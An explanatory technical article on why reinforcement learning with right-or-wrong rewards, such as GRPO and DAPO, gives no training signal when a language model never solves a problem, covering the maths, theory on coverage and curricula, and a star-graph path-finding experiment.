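# Why reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards fails when a language model never succeeds at the start

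## How a right-or-wrong reward trains a model, and when it teaches nothing

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then adapt it to particular kinds of work. A standard way to adapt it to mathematics, programming and logic is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

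When a problem has a checkable answer, a program can score the model's attempt by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the submitted code against tests. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. This correctness reward needs no human judge and is harder to cheat than a score from a second neural network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that did much to popularise the method, cites the risk of cheating as its reason for not using neural judges on reasoning tasks.

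The drawback is that an attempt that goes wrong only in the last line of arithmetic earns the same 0 as a page of gibberish. This does little harm on problems the model occasionally solves, because training can compare the successes with the failures. But if the model never solves a problem, every attempt earns 0, and there are no successes to compare with the failures.

### From attempts to an update

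*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto language models. The policy is the language model. Given a problem x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a whole response y gives π(y | x), the probability that the model writes exactly that response. A rollout is one complete response, sampled token by token from these probabilities, and the reward arrives only at its end.

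Write p for the success rate, the probability that a single rollout on the problem is correct. Training should raise p, and the direction in which to move the parameters is the gradient of p:

∇p = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here r(y) is the reward, E is the average over responses that the model might sample, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more likely. The formula amounts to sampling some responses, finding the change that would make each one more likely, and adding up those changes, weighted by reward. Responses with reward 0 drop out of the sum. The checker can be any program, since nobody has to differentiate it.

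This raw estimate is noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. For each problem it samples a group of G rollouts (64 in the original experiments, 8 or 16 in much later work) and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

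where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. The update from that problem is then

g = (1/G) · Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Training makes a rollout more likely if its reward is above its group's average and less likely if it is below, and every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Working systems also use clipping to limit how far a single update can change a token's probability, and they often penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model.

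### A group of eight, worked through

Suppose that one rollout in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, about +2.65. Each of the seven failures gets −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. The eight numbers sum to zero, so the one success receives as much upward push as the seven failures together receive downward. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives +2.47 and −0.35, which changes nothing of substance.)

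If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Some implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in the version of the gradient in *Stable-MM-R1* (2026). Others set the advantages of such a group to zero by convention, as in *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). Either way, all eight advantages are zero, and so is the update. Removing the division doesn't change this. A variant called Dr. GRPO uses r_i − mean alone, which for this group is 0 − 0.

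Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the general case into a single line. If k of the G rollouts succeed, with k strictly between 0 and G, the GRPO update on that problem is exactly

g = (√(k(G − k)) / G) · (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the correct rollouts and s₋ is the same average over the incorrect ones. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. For one success in eight it is 0.33, for four in eight it reaches its maximum of 0.5, and for none it is 0. The identity covers the first update on fresh samples and leaves aside the clip and the drift penalty. It also shows that a missing success costs more than the size of the step. With no correct rollout to average there is no s₊, and so no direction towards correctness that a larger learning rate could amplify.

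A group in which all eight succeed produces the same zero. That case is mostly benign, since the model already solves the problem.

### How often a group contains both outcomes

If the rollouts in a group are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all G succeed with probability p^G. These two events cannot happen together, so the chance that the group contains both outcomes, and hence a usable signal, is

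1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of sixteen the formula gives the following.

| Success rate p | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed | Both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | under 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | under 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85.1% | under 0.01% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 44.0% | under 0.01% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 18.5% | under 0.01% | 81.5% |
| 25% | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 99.0% |
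| 50% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 95% | under 0.01% | 44.0% | 56.0% |

At the top of the table, the chance of a mixed group is close to G × p. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the same approximation. A problem with a tenth of the success rate therefore yields a usable group about a tenth as often, which contributes to the long training times on hard problems. The same paper discusses the success rate below which most groups are useless, which is about 4.2% for G = 16 and 8.3% for G = 8. Larger groups help unless p is zero. At p = 0.1%, increasing G from 16 to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 1.6% to 6%.

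Bay and Yearick tested the formula on the Big-Math collection of 215,608 problems, each with 64 logged attempts by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The formula predicted that 44% of groups of eight attempts would have uniform rewards. When they drew groups of eight directly from the logs, 43% did.

### What zero successes can mean

Researchers usually describe difficulty with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If rollouts are independent and each is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A measured pass@k of zero means that none of the k sampled rollouts was correct, but p may still be above zero.

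If the true success rate is p, the model fails 128 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^128. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 2.3%, so 128 straight failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 2.3%. The remaining range includes rates with very different effects on training. At 2.3%, nearly a third of groups of sixteen would contain a success, and ordinary GRPO would improve the model. At 0.1%, the model would fail all 128 attempts in 88% of trials, and fewer than one group in sixty would contain a success to learn from.

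Success rates estimated from smaller samples are even less certain. Ellison and colleagues estimate each problem's success rate from four rollouts. They add half a success and half a failure to the count, so 0 out of 4 gives an estimate of 10% instead of zero. When they removed this correction, accuracy fell slightly.

Some problems are out of a model's reach, but the number of failures is seldom the best evidence of this. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built fifteen professional tasks that depend on a short private document of house rules and tools. One rule, for example, fixes a baseline denominator at 235 when 240 would be just as reasonable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its trials with the document and none without it. With only five trials per task in each condition, the true pass rate without the document could still be as high as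 45% for any one task. The design of the tasks is better evidence, because when a task depends on an arbitrary convention that isn't in the instructions, an agent can follow it only by luck. Neither better reasoning nor more reinforcement learning of the ordinary kind would change that.

A reward of zero can also be an artefact of measurement, most often because of the token limit. Every training system caps the length of a rollout. If a model hits the cap halfway through a sound solution, it has given no final answer, so the checker returns 0. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of failed and repaired runs, describes this happening on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A cap of 256 tokens cut off every rollout, which made the task look impossible. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, about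 3% of rollouts hit the limit, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on hard problems, makes the same point about research results. When problems look hard only because of a short length limit, a model tends to quickly learn to solve them, since it can compress its reasoning without discovering anything new. A method that appears to solve such problems may therefore have only taught the model to be brief. To keep these problems out of its hard set, the study allowed rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens and sampled as many as 128 per problem.

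Truncation also harms training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that penalising cut-off rollouts adds noise, because some of them contained correct reasoning. Leaving cut-off rollouts out of the loss raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 30 to 36.

It is worth inspecting the checker before concluding that the model can't solve a problem. A checker that compares strings will reject "1/2" if the stored answer is "0.5", so Verma advises comparing values instead.

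### What still moves the parameters when every attempt fails

An all-failed group contributes nothing through the correctness reward, but the parameters of a real system may move anyway.

Many systems reward format as well as correctness. DeepSeek-R1's rule-based reward is the sum of an accuracy term and a format term with equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes a version with three levels: −1 for a response that ignores the required layout, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right layout, and 1 for a correct answer in the right layout. If the model gives eight wrong answers and four are properly laid out, the mean reward is −0.75, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update is full-sized, but it trains only layout. Once the model has mastered the layout, all eight wrong answers earn −0.5 and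 the advantages return to zero. Verma describes a dashboard that shows the format reward rising to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. The remedy in that case is to reward format only when the answer is correct, which stops the misleading climb but again leaves no training signal on problems that the model never solves. DAPO's graduated penalty for very long responses acts much like a format reward, since it can give wrong answers different rewards based on their length.

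The update can also include a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the starting model (the model before reinforcement learning began). In a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (59%) in which the rewards did not vary and only this penalty guided the update. That count includes groups in which every answer was correct. When the reference is the starting model, the pull is zero until training has changed the model. Several systems, including DAPO, leave the penalty out.

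Training steps also mix many problems. A group that succeeds on one problem changes parameters that the model uses on all the others, so p on a failing problem may rise or fall as a result. Verma nearly cancelled a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because about 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The remaining steps had mixed groups with an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from them.

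Rescoring failures as −1 achieves nothing under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the shift. DAPO uses +1 and −1, and its all-failed groups still give no learning signal. A method can instead skip the group average and give every failed rollout a fixed advantage of −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Each sampled failure then becomes less likely. Since probabilities must sum to one, other responses become more likely, but on a hard problem nearly all of those are wrong as well. If p is exactly zero, the average of these updates over everything the model might sample is also exactly zero, because the terms ∇ log π, weighted by their own probabilities, always cancel. Any single step then contains only sampling noise. If p is slightly above zero, the average update does point towards success, but its size shrinks in proportion to p. Researchers have proposed cleverer ways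 to use failed groups, but these need some further source of information.

None of these forces directs the model toward the correct answer. Suppose the stored answer is 117 and none of the model's sixteen attempts reached it. If the stored answer were instead 118, which no attempt reached either, every reward, advantage and parameter change would be the same. The correct answer enters the calculation only through the checker, and sixteen "wrong" results show only that those sixteen responses were wrong.

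### Why supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to imitate a given response token by token. It maximises log π(y* | x), where y* is a solution written by a person or another model. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies ∇ log π. In SFT, the response comes from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the response, and the coefficient is the advantage plus a term from the KL penalty.

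Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) differ most when success is rare. In reinforcement learning, the gradient of p equals p times the average of ∇ log π over correct responses. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the factor p is one millionth, and most samples contain no correct response. As Cetin and colleagues note, reinforcement learning on correctness gives no gradient before the first success, whereas the supervised objective always uses the correct response. The SFT gradient has no factor of p, so it includes that response from the first step, even if the model would almost never have written it.

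The obvious drawback is that somebody has to supply y*. Datasets for reinforcement learning often contain only final answers, which don't show the model how to reach them. Qu and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to have people write the kind of long reasoning that current models produce. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it can work without such material, but only if the model finds some solutions itself. The first GRPO experiments easily met that condition because they drew their questions from the model's earlier supervised training set. Even then, reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer correct more often but left pass@k roughly unchanged.

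### How common the condition is

All-failed groups are common on widely used training sets. DAPO-MATH-17K contains about 17,000 competition-style problems with integer answers, which a program can check reliably. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on these problems, with 32 attempts per problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model got at least one correct answer on fewer than half of the problems.

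That figure includes some problems that are merely difficult, because thirty-two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9%. At that rate, most groups of sixteen attempts would contain both successes and failures. The limit of 16,000 tokens may account for a few more of the problems by cutting attempts short, since the same researchers allowed twice as many tokens when they selected problems as truly hard. The figure also depends on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 attempts on only 4% of problems in Big-Math, a broader and easier collection.

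Measurements during training are consistent with this. Ellison and colleagues trained two Qwen models on DAPO-Math problems with eight answers per group. Averaged over the whole run, only 46% of groups had mixed rewards for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 53% for the 4-billion one. In the remaining groups, the answers were all wrong or all right. SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion reports that 85% of groups in another run carried no gradient at the worst point.

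In Verma's first serious attempt at reinforcement learning, the task was far beyond the starting model and the reward was a binary exact check. The logged reward was 0.000 at every step from the first through the 156th. Because the rewards within each group were all the same, they could not change the model, so the later steps sampled from much the same policy as the first and only measured again a success rate near zero. Waiting would have helped only if a lucky success was close, and the dashboard could not show whether one was. Verma switched to an easier starting task and raised the difficulty gradually, after which the reward began to climb. Verma now samples some groups before every launch to confirm that their rewards vary. Another habit from the same book is to log the share of all-wrong groups separately from the share of all-right ones. The average reward is the same whether the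 model solves every problem half the time or always solves half the problems and never the other half, but the model can learn only in the first case.

### Why training systems throw the failed groups away

Many systems discard groups with equal rewards. The best-known rule is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems until it has filled the batch with groups that contain at least one success and one failure. If 48 of the 64 groups in a batch contribute no gradient, the averaged gradient is about a quarter of the size it would otherwise be, and it is noisier because it comes from only 16 problems. Filtering also keeps the number of useful groups constant, which would otherwise vary from step to step. In *DAPO*, adding dynamic sampling as the last of several improvements raised the AIME score from 42 to 50.

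Ellison and colleagues measured 1.48 times as many generated groups per update with the filter as without it. Other developers reduce this extra sampling by filtering problems in advance, and Tian and colleagues describe dropping tasks with a measured pass rate of zero or one as routine.

Discarding an all-failed group takes nothing away from the current update, because the group's gradient was zero. The loss comes from spending later samples on other problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes giving harder problems more rollouts, argues that with a fixed group size the filter removes hard problems almost automatically and tilts training towards those of middling difficulty. With groups of sixteen, a problem at p = 0.1% survives dynamic sampling 1.6% of the times it is drawn. If training on other problems happens to raise p, it will survive more often. But if someone deletes the problem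 before training, after a handful of failures under a short token limit, the model never tries it again, even if it has since become able to solve it.

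## How the starting success rate determines training time

Mixed groups give an update its direction, but how many updates it takes to raise a low success rate is a separate question. The simplest case has one problem and two possible responses, one right and one wrong.

### One right response, one wrong

The policy has a single adjustable number θ and picks the right response with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Plain policy gradient, also called REINFORCE, moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, which here is p itself. The slope of p in θ is p(1 − p). With learning rate η, and with training steps treated as continuous time t,

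dθ/dt = ηp(1 − p)

Moving θ changes p at the rate p(1 − p) again, which gives

dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)²

When success is rare, both factors of p slow its growth. One arises because few samples succeed. The other arises because a given change in θ changes p by a given proportion, which adds little when p is small.

For small p the equation is close to dp/dt = ηp². Starting from p₀, its solution is p₀/(1 − ηp₀t), which stays near p₀ for a long time and then shoots up as t approaches 1/(ηp₀). Escape from a small starting value therefore takes a time of order 1/(ηp₀). The full equation gives the exact time to reach a success rate of 50%:

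[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / η

A run that starts at a 0.1% success rate spends about 90% of this time below 1%. Its training curve looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although the same equation holds throughout. Raising the learning rate η helps only up to a point, because the first success takes 1/p₀ rollouts on average regardless of η.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which for a very large group is √(p(1 − p)). The equation becomes dp/dt = η(p(1 − p))^(3/2), and the time to reach 50% falls to 2(1 − 2p₀)/(η√(p₀(1 − p₀))), of order 1/(η√p₀). Groups of realistic size don't achieve this large a reduction. When G × p is well below 1, nearly every group contains either no success or exactly one. By Bay and Yearick's identity, a group with one success pushes θ by √(G − 1)/G, and the probability of such a group is about G × p. The average push is then p√(G −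 1), which is proportional to p again. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shortens the wait by a factor of about 4 for groups of sixteen but doesn't change its dependence on 1/p₀.

The table gives the time to reach a 50% success rate, in units of 1/η. The division also changes the effective step size, so the times are best compared down each column.

| Starting success rate | Plain policy gradient | Divided by std, very large groups | Divided by std, groups of 16 |
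|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | about 270 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,027 | 2,000 | about 258,000 |

### Why long solutions start so low

Long solutions can easily have a success rate as low as one in a million. If a solution needs n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability q independently of the others, then the success rate is p = qⁿ. With q at 90%, the success rate is 12% for 20 steps, 0.5% for 50 and 0.003% for 100. Under the 1/p₀ rule, every ten extra steps at that q nearly triple the training time.

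Treating a solution as a chain of independent steps is a simplification, because a model can notice and repair a mistake, and most problems can be solved in more than one way. A model can also guess the right answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, so guessing can keep p from falling below that level however long the problem is. These lucky successes do little to improve the model, because the reward reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before the guess.

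### Coverage and the base model barrier

Over a whole training set, the quantity that corresponds to 1/p₀ is called coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it for a policy π as

C = E[ 1 / π(best responses | x) ]

where the average runs over problems x. With a correctness reward, the best responses are the correct ones, and C is the average number of attempts needed to see a success. Small values are good. Sampling alone can exploit good coverage: if a model makes N attempts at each problem and a checker picks out a correct one, the share of problems left unsolved is at most C/N. Because C is an average of reciprocals, the worst problems dominate it. If the model always solves 99% of the problems and solves the rest once in a million attempts, C is about 10,000.

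Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how far training on outcome rewards can get when starting from a given base model (the model after pre-training). Their policy is a language model reduced to its last layer. It scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights. Every problem has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k choices for each token. They assume that some setting of the weights scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin γ when the earlier tokens are correct.

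On problems where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, a variant of policy gradient raises that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/α term corresponds to 1/p₀ in the two-response model. The barrier appears when the target is an average error of ε over all problems, because the number of checks then depends on how improbable the correct response is on the hardest fraction ε of them. If the base model does no better on those problems than choosing tokens at random, the number of checks can grow like k^N.

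A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. The same paper constructs cases in which every method limited to the base model and outcome rewards needs about as many checks. Ordinary supervised pre-training doesn't solve the problem either. With n labelled examples, it reaches an error of about 1/(nγ²), but using outcome rewards to reduce the error below that level takes exponentially many checks. These worst-case lower bounds show that some families of problems are this hard, but a particular training set may be much easier.

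In a synthetic test with 128-token responses and 32 choices per token, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² on 4 of 32 clusters of problems. Four thousand steps of policy gradient with outcome rewards did not raise the probability on any of those four clusters, but did raise it on clusters where it started higher.

### When feedback on each step is exponentially cheaper

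Opening a combination lock with four dials of ten digits can take up to 10,000 tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, it takes at most 40. The click is process feedback, a reward for each correct step. Without the clicks, the lock gives only outcome feedback, because it either opens or stays shut.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the same reduction for their model. They assume a program that checks after every token whether the response so far is correct. The learner tries tokens at the first position until one passes, then moves to the second, and so on. In the worst case, this replaces the k^N term in the number of checks with about N × k. In the synthetic test, the term falls from a 193-digit number to about 4,000. The base model can also be weaker at the start, since it has to find the next correct token only after a correct opening. Training with process rewards raised the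 average probability on the four clusters where outcome rewards had left it at zero. However, the theorem assumes an accurate step checker, and for most mathematics problems nobody has a program that can tell whether a partial solution is on the right track.

Outcome feedback isn't always much worse than process feedback. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) measure a task's difficulty by its coverability, which is low if a single fixed mixture of situations gives reasonable weight to everything that any policy under consideration might encounter. They show that when coverability is bounded, learning from outcome rewards takes only about H times as many episodes as learning from process rewards, where H is the number of steps. They also construct two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d parameters, where learning takes about d²/ε² episodes with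 process rewards but a number exponential in d with outcome rewards.

The near-equality is of limited use for text. Each different opening of a response is a new situation, so coverability grows exponentially with length if the policy is unrestricted. The algorithm behind the result also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round, and the guarantee doesn't apply to GRPO.

### Plateaus and sudden mastery

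Training sets mix easy and hard problems, and this mix can help a model learn to solve problems of lengths that it could not learn from if trained on them alone. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which a model applies a sequence of L operations to a starting state and earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The small transformer in the paper already performs any single operation almost perfectly, so training only has to teach its attention layer which operation comes next. The proofs also assume that operations applied in the wrong order almost never produce the right final state, and they hold in the limit of a very large number of states, S.

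Policy gradient learns the task from outcome rewards when the task length L is at most some fixed length m. When L exceeds 2m, the untrained model's success rate is about 1/S, the rate of a blind guess among S possible answers, and the gradient shrinks exponentially with L. The model still earns some reward, but nearly all of it comes from lucky guesses, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model every intermediate state, avoids this vanishing gradient.

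The paper then considers training on a mixture of lengths, each R times the one before. A length counts as visible once its success rate reaches 1%, and as mastered at 99%. If R grows with S, the wait between mastering one length and the next becoming visible is of order S^(m−1) times the longest length, divided by the learning rate. Once the next length is visible, the model masters it quickly, in a time that doesn't include the factor S^(m−1). If R is a constant such as 2, the wait is shorter by a factor of at least S^(m²/(m+R)), up to logarithmic factors, and the model progresses smoothly from one length to the next.

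In the chain of independent steps, raising q, the chance of getting each step right, from 99% to 99.9% lifts the success rate from 90% to 99% on ten-step problems and from 0.004% to 37% on thousand-step problems. Training on short problems keeps improving the individual steps even after the success rate on those problems has nearly levelled off, but the success rate on long problems stays near zero until that improvement is almost complete. Adding hundred-step problems to the mixture provides a strong signal throughout this range, because their success rate rises from 37% to 90%. Researchers have also seen a sudden jump in success when training models on programs for Manufactoria puzzles.

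### Coverage can get worse during training

In problems with more than two responses, the starting success rate alone doesn't determine training time, because the success rate can fall before it rises. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the gap to the best reward after t exact gradient updates by 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. This bound guarantees fast learning from a high starting success rate only if c stays close to that rate.

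If a policy gives probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20% to three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the average reward is 0.73. Policy gradient changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 for the best response and 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119 for the second best. The second best response's score rises so much faster that the best response becomes less likely, even though its own score and the average reward are both rising.

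Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this can be severe by constructing a single problem on which the starting coverage is at most 6, so the base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE still lowers that probability until coverage is exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the desired gap to the best reward, and training then takes exponentially many steps to recover. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause this. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty must be weak to let the policy get within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the drop only after most of it has happened.

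The construction requires graded rewards. With one problem and a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward equals the probability of a correct response, so the two rise and fall together. The theorem therefore applies more directly to partial credit, a common remedy when a model never succeeds, than to the correctness reward itself. With many problems, though, the average correctness reward can rise while the success rate on some of them falls.

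The paper proposes penalising drift from a recent copy of the policy and regularly replacing that copy, which can remove the collapse. The penalty can then be strong, because each round only has to make a small improvement. If every round reaches its target exactly, each one multiplies the odds of a correct response by a constant, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of C. But actual rounds work from samples, and replacing the copy doesn't make rare successes any easier to find. For policies with fixed features, the paper's bound on the number of samples still grows in proportion to C.

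### What a learner gains by choosing its problems

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many fewer rollouts a learner needs if it concentrates on the problems it currently gets wrong. The paper assumes that some model in the available class is perfect, that each problem has one correct answer, and that the starting model writes the correct chain of reasoning with probability at least 1/C on every problem. The last assumption is stricter than the average coverage defined earlier. The simplest method samples about C responses to each problem and trains on the correct ones. To reach an error of ε, it needs on the order of D × C/ε rollouts, where D measures the complexity of the model class.

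The algorithm adapts boosting, a technique for combining weak predictors. It trains a short series of models, each to only 75% accuracy, giving more weight to problems that earlier models got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. Training each model takes only about D problems, so the total number of rollouts falls to about D × C + D/ε. With D = 100, C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is 110,000 rollouts instead of 10 million, leaving out logarithmic factors. When a teacher can supply worked solutions, boosting also cuts the number of solutions needed from about D/ε to about D. Neither version can produce a first success, and the reinforcement learning version drops problems without coverage.

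The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), lets the learner make its own problems. The task is again to track a state through T steps, where an unknown rule determines each state from the previous state and the current input. The starting model is competent only on blocks of B steps. If it gets half of its ten-step blocks right, it completes a thousand steps about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which rules out direct training. The algorithm cuts long problems into blocks, uses boosting to train on the blocks until errors are rare enough that a whole chain is likely to be right, and joins the results. The training required depends on coverage at length B rather than length T, and grows about linearly with T/B.

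This result depends largely on two assumptions. The current state must contain everything relevant about the past, so that any middle stretch is a complete problem. The verifier must also be able to check the state at any step. It still returns only right or wrong, but using it on shorter problems amounts to process feedback. Mathematical proofs seldom split this way, though starting from part of a known solution uses a similar structure, and a separate theorem on prefixes covers one such method.

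### Many problems, one set of parameters

The 1/p₀ rule treats a problem as if the model trained on nothing else. With shared parameters, the success rate on problem i changes with the updates from every problem j:

dp_i/dt = η Σ_j ∇p_i · ∇p_j

Each ∇p_i contains a factor of p_i, so training on a hard problem changes its own success rate at a speed proportional to p_i². Training on another problem, one that the model solves about half the time, changes the hard problem's success rate at a speed proportional only to p_i. If this second effect is positive and steady, with strength c, then roughly dp_i/dt = ηc × p_i, and the success rate grows exponentially. The escape time is then of order ln(1/p₀)/(ηc). With a starting success rate of one in a million and c = 0.01, escape takes about 1,300 units of time, compared with a million when the model trains on the hard problem alone.

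The same formula predicts that success on the hard problem decays exponentially if c is negative, which happens when the two problems call for conflicting changes to the model. If the problems have nothing in common, c is zero and the 1/p₀ rule applies again. The easier problem also helps less as the model comes close to mastering it, because its gradient vanishes. The starting model's low p₀ therefore doesn't reliably predict how a mixed run will go unless c is also known, and none of these theorems gives c for a language model. Experiments with easier problems, such as those on searching a star graph, in effect test when c is positive.

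The choice of test problems matters for the same reason. In the synthetic test of the base model barrier, the inputs clustered around 32 directions at right angles to one another, so success on one cluster could do little to help another. This may be part of why the model never improved on four of the clusters.

There is less evidence from neural networks with shared parameters, but some of it supports the theory. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. The researchers first trained a small network towards wrong labels for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps. The longer the network had trained towards wrong labels, the higher its error after policy gradient training, so sharing parameters across images did not remove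 the effect of a bad start. Huang, Wen and colleagues trained models on multiplication with different mixtures of digit lengths. Models improved steadily when the lengths were closely spaced, but when the lengths were widely spaced, success on the longer multiplications stayed at zero for long periods, then jumped late or never improved.

As evidence for the barrier, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compare Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 competition-style mathematics problems, sampling 64 responses per problem from each model. The post-trained model succeeds more often across most of the difficulty range, but both models score zero on the hardest problems. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, since 64 failures on a problem are consistent with a success rate of up to about 4.6%.

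## Searching a star graph, and when easier problems help

If a model never solves a problem, one simple response is to train it on easier problems as well. In the equations for shared parameters, this works if the term c is positive, so that progress on the easy problems also raises the success rate on the hard one. Experiments have had mixed results. Adding smaller graphs raised a small model's success rate on a path-finding puzzle from zero to about 85%, but adding easier competition problems to a set of hard ones slowed a larger model's progress on the hard ones.

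### The puzzle

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle about star graphs, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had introduced a year earlier. A star graph has a central node from which several branches extend, each a chain of nodes. The model receives a jumbled list of the graph's edges, the central node as its starting point and the far end of one branch as its destination. It has to write out the path between them. The example prompt in the paper lists six edges:

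81,252   97,124   285,182   97,285   97,81   124,199

The path must run from 97 to 252. Three edges contain 97, so the first step could be to 124, 285 or 81. Node 124 leads only to 199 and node 285 only to 182, both dead ends. Node 81 leads to 252, so the answer is 97, 81, 252. The checker compares the whole path with the correct one and gives a reward of 0 if any node is wrong.

This example has three branches of three nodes, counting the centre. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes, which makes 90 edges. The task needs no outside knowledge. The destination appears in only one edge, so a solver can start there and trace the branch back to the centre in nine look-ups. Language models do badly if they have to state the path immediately, but they can find it if they write out their search. A program can generate graphs of any size, so the difficulty is easy to control.

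Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, made five attempts at each problem, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. Runs ended after 1,000 training steps or 24 hours on four H100 GPUs, whichever came first. Two methods whose steps took about five times as long got about five times as much time. On the hard graphs, no method ever earned a reward. If the stated batch size of 32 counts problems, each step contained 160 attempts, and even 100 steps without a success would put the success rate below about 0.02% at 95% confidence. Choosing the wrong branch can't be the only difficulty, because a model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would succeed a tenth of the time.

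### Why four methods fail from zero

Dr. GRPO, the simplest of the four methods, learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, so its failure was expected. The other three are supposed to do better when rewards are sparse.

VinePPO splits a response into steps and gives each step its own advantage. It samples three continuations from the point before a step and three from the point after it, then subtracts the average reward before from the average reward after. If one of three continuations succeeds before the step and two of three succeed after it, the step's advantage is +1/3. On the hard graphs, no continuation succeeded from any point, so every advantage was 0. Sampling more continuations did not help. VinePPO only redistributes the correctness reward within a response, though it can look like a dense reward.

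Progress rewards use the same calculation, except that a different policy, called the prover, generates the continuations. The method multiplies the resulting step advantages by five and adds them to the ordinary advantage. The standard prover takes the best of four attempts by the starting model, which never solved a hard graph either.

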